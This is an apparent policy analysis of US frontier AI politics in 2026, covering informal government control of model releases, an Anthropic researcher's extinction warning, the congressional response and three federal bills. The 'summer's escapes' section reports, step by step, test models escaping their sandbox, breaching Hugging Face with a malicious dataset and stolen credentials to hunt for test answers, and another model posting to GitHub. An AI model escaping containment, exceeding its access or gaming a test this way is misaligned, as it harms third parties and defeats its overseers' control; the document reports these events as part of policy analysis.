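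*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models early. It also reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The consequences of refusing are a better guide than either label. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, Anthropic refused, and the letter followed. A company that knows this can't treat the next request as optional, so Conner is right about the practical effect, at least for the summer of 2026. But a real licensing law would give companies published criteria and a way to appeal, and it would bind officials as well as developers. The current arrangement works only as long as companies would rather comply than challenge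 the government's legal theory in court.

Sacks had predicted in May that voluntary vetting would become licensing. In June he was defending the action that did most to prove it.

### What moved the officials

The companies' disclosures best explain the timing of the government's actions. Bessent met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and the June letter followed Amazon's report. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that developers, rather than the government, were driving the debate over AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the June order. If Anthropic had said nothing, the government might have learned from an attack what such models could do.

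Safety advocates still had some part in this, because some of them run Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models. A company with other beliefs might have sold Mythos to anyone who could pay. But Anthropic may also have seen more commercial value than such a company would in announcing that its product was too dangerous to release, so the decision isn't evidence of conscience alone.

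National security concerns explain the form of the response. Bessent's worry about hackers getting into banks didn't depend on believing in superintelligence, and Commerce said it feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse the models. The order had the NSA decide which models were dangerous and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the June letter, writing that it showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's experience is evidence against a grudge being the only motive. Still, the government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order, so bad relations may have affected how harshly it acted.

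Earlier advocates and testing institutes influenced the decision less than they influenced what followed. Anthropic and OpenAI had let government testers examine their models since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes, and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Officials designing the order could also look at a British review process, according to reporting quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's new filter. Without the center, the Commerce Department would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's word that the filter worked.

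But the testers don't seem to have asked for the ban. Anthropic says the testers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the decision hadn't gone through interagency review. The advocates deserve some credit for the testing, and for the beliefs that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but little for the letter.

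The letter refutes the strong claim that governments act only on documented harm, because it set a binding limit before anyone was known to have been hurt by the models it covered. AI-assisted hacking wasn't purely hypothetical, since Chinese state hackers had used an earlier Claude model against about 30 organisations in 2025, but that attack had produced no such limit. The difference in 2026, before the summer's attacks by AI agents, was that the models had become more skilled.

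A demonstrated capability has some advantages over a forecast, because officials can have their own staff repeat the test and don't have to accept anyone's view of where AI is heading. Cybersecurity also already had agencies, budgets and legal powers, so the government could act within ten weeks of learning about Mythos. Advocates who worry about losing control of AI can't rely on demonstrations for every danger, because some of the abilities they fear may be hard to demonstrate safely and others may appear only when it is too late to respond.

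### Objections from both sides

Opponents of AI regulation disliked the outcome as much as the advocates did. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand anything in return for approval, and might start with safety tests and move on to what a model may say. RANE, a risk consultancy, thinks the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Some in the industry had begun to miss Biden's approach, according to a Politico story cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

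Many advocates wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but not in this way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic wanted a process based in law and technical facts, and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is a serious problem for advocates, because if officials punish a harmless flaw in one model and ignore the same flaw in others, companies learn to work on their relations with the White House rather than on reducing the danger.

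Both camps also objected to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and shared some details with a few technology companies, but didn't publish it. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right demanded its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test itself secret, since developers could train their models to look harmless on it, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it. Conner points out that under secret rules the government could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

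Free-market critics of the arrangement disagree with safety advocates about what should replace it. The critics want the government to have no veto over model releases, while advocates generally want Congress to create a veto with clear limits, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Without a statute, a president can drop the policy as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order. Commerce reversed its ban in 18 days, after negotiations that the public couldn't follow. But the reason for the policy will probably remain, because later models are likely to be better at hacking. The administration had spent its first year dismantling safety rules, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes, but it then imposed a stricter limit than any its predecessor had tried, perhaps because of this risk.

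## The extinction warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon didn't point to any victims or reveal any secrets, but by the end of the week dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that only documented harm moves politics. However, AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, so the warning may not have been the only cause of the response.

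### The summer's escapes

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its new models, and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describe how it happened:

1. OpenAI gave the models an internal hacking test called ExploitGym, after deliberately reducing their safeguards.
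2. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They used it to get out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and onto the open internet.
3. They used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes data.
4. They gained higher access rights and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems, partly with stolen credentials, looking for the answers to the test.

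Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which took place over a weekend. The company detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, so the attack is poor evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for ordinary customers, but better evidence of how well the company could contain its models. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

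The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real systems during tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

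### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

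The signatories feared that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than anyone could understand or control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful competitors, and a country might too. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a collective slowdown would need a way for participants to verify each other's compliance. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this.

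The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause. Their letter was milder than the one from 2023, whose signatories wanted AI companies to stop for six months. But many of the 2026 signatories worked on the systems that a slowdown would affect, so officials couldn't dismiss them as outsiders.

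The letter was also less of a revolt than it might seem, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Asking for tools that don't exist yet requires very little of a company, which can keep building in the meantime and point out that nobody has given it a safe way to stop.

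### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but they believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

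Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under that pressure and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he never called the work fake. He gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months after he left, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

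Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what people should do about the danger. This is only partly fair. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a technology blog, quotes Coxon as writing that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But only governments and companies can impose a ban, so Coxon gave ordinary readers a frightening claim and little they could do about it.

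The resignation was unusual because colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

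Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Marks as saying that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

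Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, so AlgorithmWatch's objection to such numbers applies to it. Estimates of this size weren't new either. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is more alarming mainly because it covers only ten years and comes from someone whose job is to prevent that outcome.

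On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed the idea. But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution.

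### Why so many people saw it

Coxon's first post got over 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about 1 million views in two days.

When it counts a post's views, X can count the same person several times, and it includes people who scroll past without reading. Nobody can therefore tell from the number of views whether the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", as the Associated Press story that Fortune published says.

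Reposts are a somewhat better measure of interest than views, because people have to choose to repost. By 13 September, Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts and 169 million views, or about one repost per thousand views. Sharma's had about five per thousand. Coxon's warning still spread much further, but a larger share of his audience may have seen it only because X's software showed it to them.

| Resignation | Views | Response from colleagues | After the summer's attacks | Public mood on local data centres |
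|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Mostly silence | No | Little organised opposition |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Mostly silence | No | Turning against them |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Over 100 million | Public agreement | Yes | Large majority opposed |

Three possible explanations for Coxon's reach all became true between February and September 2026, so the view counts can't separate them.

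Paddo credits the colleagues, because one person's resignation is easy to dismiss but harder to dismiss when the head of alignment science endorses it and adds a number. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Yet insiders had said similar things before. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023, and over a thousand employees had signed the July letter. The admission that Anthropic had no plan was more specific than either the statement or the letter.

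The summer's attacks gave people a reason to believe Coxon that they hadn't had when Leike and Sharma resigned. Marks cited the attacks in support of his own warning, and Engagious had found in August that the Hugging Face story made talk of catastrophe seem more plausible to its focus groups. The attacks had also alarmed some legislators before Coxon posted. On 3 September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". But the attacks don't fully explain the political response in September, because the July letter got a much weaker one even though it appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

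Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on, but by September 2026 many people already distrusted the industry. The timing fits this explanation, but a person can resent a higher electricity bill without believing the extinction warnings, and nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's posts were worried about data centres.

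Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. If they keep hearing a claim, it seems more plausible, so they repeat it and others hear it more. Something close to an accident, such as who shares a post in the first hour, can set off a cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

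Some evidence supports this. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts went up, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo sees this as an ordinary press embargo, which seems right, but the posts still had help early on, when it matters most.

*The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, compares the alarm to a panic he once started by telling students in a computer lab that a virus was spreading through their machines. The comparison describes how fear spreads well, but it is a poor guide to whether the fear is justified, because Cantrill had invented the virus and the attack on Hugging Face really happened.

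Other sceptics, including Benthall (2026) in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Benthall also argues that more mundane harms are far likelier. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. It would have been a strange way to attract investors, because although AI's power may raise a company's value, saying that the company has no plan for controlling AI creates a risk its lawyers may have to disclose.

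The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. The attacks made the warning believable, the colleagues' replies made it news, and repetition probably accounts for much of the remaining effect. Politicians' later statements are better evidence than view counts for judging which cause mattered for policy.

### The response in Congress

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

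Many of their proposals were older than the warning, as Kingdon would have expected. Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause advanced AI. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on a bill they had introduced the previous year to set up a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. Lichtenberg also counts a British proposal to ban out-of-control AI as part of the response, but this seems to be Alex Sobel's bill, which Sobel introduced hours before Coxon posted.

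In 2024, Representative Ted Lieu wanted to know "the threat or the harm" before he would back a law. By September 2026, he was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems.

Coxon's extinction warning seems to have made the issue urgent, but Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on attacks by AI agents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that agents could damage the country's computer systems. Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

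Some lawmakers found the warning counterproductive. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, who declined to be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. Strategists who favour concrete messages would expect this reaction. But the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. So a warning that fails to convince a politician can still help create an institution its author would want.

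The AI industry didn't agree on what regulation it wanted, although Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulating AI "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let companies police themselves.

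Anthropic's proposal also disappointed the advocates. In October, five weeks after Amodei agreed with Coxon on television, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

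Congress didn't vote on any of the frontier safety bills before the election. On 11 September, Solender reported that the House had four working days left before a six-week recess. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of the remaining time before the recess for a bill on data centres, a visible problem that voters were complaining about, but showed no interest in a wider law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) found the same problem in the Senate, where John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce another kill-switch bill.

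Congress's inaction after the warnings doesn't prove that extinction warnings are especially weak. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had also stalled repeatedly, even though the harms it addresses have documented victims. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't passed a budget either. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and Congress evidently didn't treat the September warnings as one.

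### The coalition letter

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, arguing that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together required a strong response. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they described the most advanced AI as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity."

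The signatories made three demands of any federal law:

- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.
- Federal rules should be a floor that lets states go further.

The signatories are more surprising than the demands. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute and an officer of MIRI signed, as expected. So did Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which had built their reputations on other subjects. Their signatures suggest that these three groups did not think extinction warnings distracted from the harms they care about.

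The letter's main demands were about frontier AI, and the signatories put safety rules for children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention. Anton Leicht had worried about the opposite outcome, in which existential risk would drop out of a law once advocates joined forces with more popular causes. Groups such as Common Sense Media gave up little by signing, because they could pursue the chatbot rules separately, and they gained allies against preemption. But a letter is easier to agree on than a bill, and the coalition hadn't yet had to decide which demands to trade away.

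### From "hoax" to task force

President Trump at first made action less likely. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, was equally struck that companies were asking for rules, but thought it was a reason to listen to them. Both exaggerated how new such requests were, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for a licensing scheme in 2023.

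On 4 October, less than three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced an AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force. The Washington Examiner reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead it. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as America stayed ahead of China. Later that month Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

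It is hard to say how much Coxon and his colleagues influenced the decision to create the task force. The administration had been controlling access to powerful models since June because of their hacking capabilities, and senators had held their hearing on rogue AI four days before the announcement. An election was also approaching, and AI was rising quickly among voters' priorities. The warnings probably contributed to that rise, but so did campaign advertisements and anger about data centres.

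The Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so the deadline seems to depend on the kind of pressure that made "voluntary" early access hard to refuse in the summer. If the companies comply, they will be accepting an audit requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

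The task force counts as a new institution on the scale of influence, and its audit deadline could become a binding limit if the government enforces it. If only documented harm influenced policy, a warning should not have achieved this much. But officials had also seen AI agents break into companies, so the case is much weaker evidence that extinction warnings influence policy than it would have been a year earlier.

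### Three federal proposals

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which meets the coalition's third demand. Hashim and colleagues, whose publication favours stronger rules, compare the proposals.

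| Feature | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One (Maloy) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding standards, which also cover internal use |
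| Limits on the pace of AI progress | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't meet the coalition's first demand, because it wouldn't have the government set binding standards. The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into a licensing system established by law, so it might satisfy people who liked what the government did in June but not how it did it.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a company's models become more capable, or how much the company puts into developing them. The center could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

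The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 AI systems will do research better than any human. If that forecast is right, research would already be automated by the time the draft's limits on it took effect.

Coxon's warning doesn't account for all of this. Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July, and it already allowed the government to suspend a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act resembles what the administration had been doing since June. The clearest new idea is the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace, which address the problem that over a thousand AI company employees had raised in the July letter. In the autumn, more politicians became willing to put their names to such measures,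 and all three proposals dropped provisions to override the states. Democrats' victory in November helps explain the second change.

Like the chatbot bills, these proposals will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but hasn't joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.
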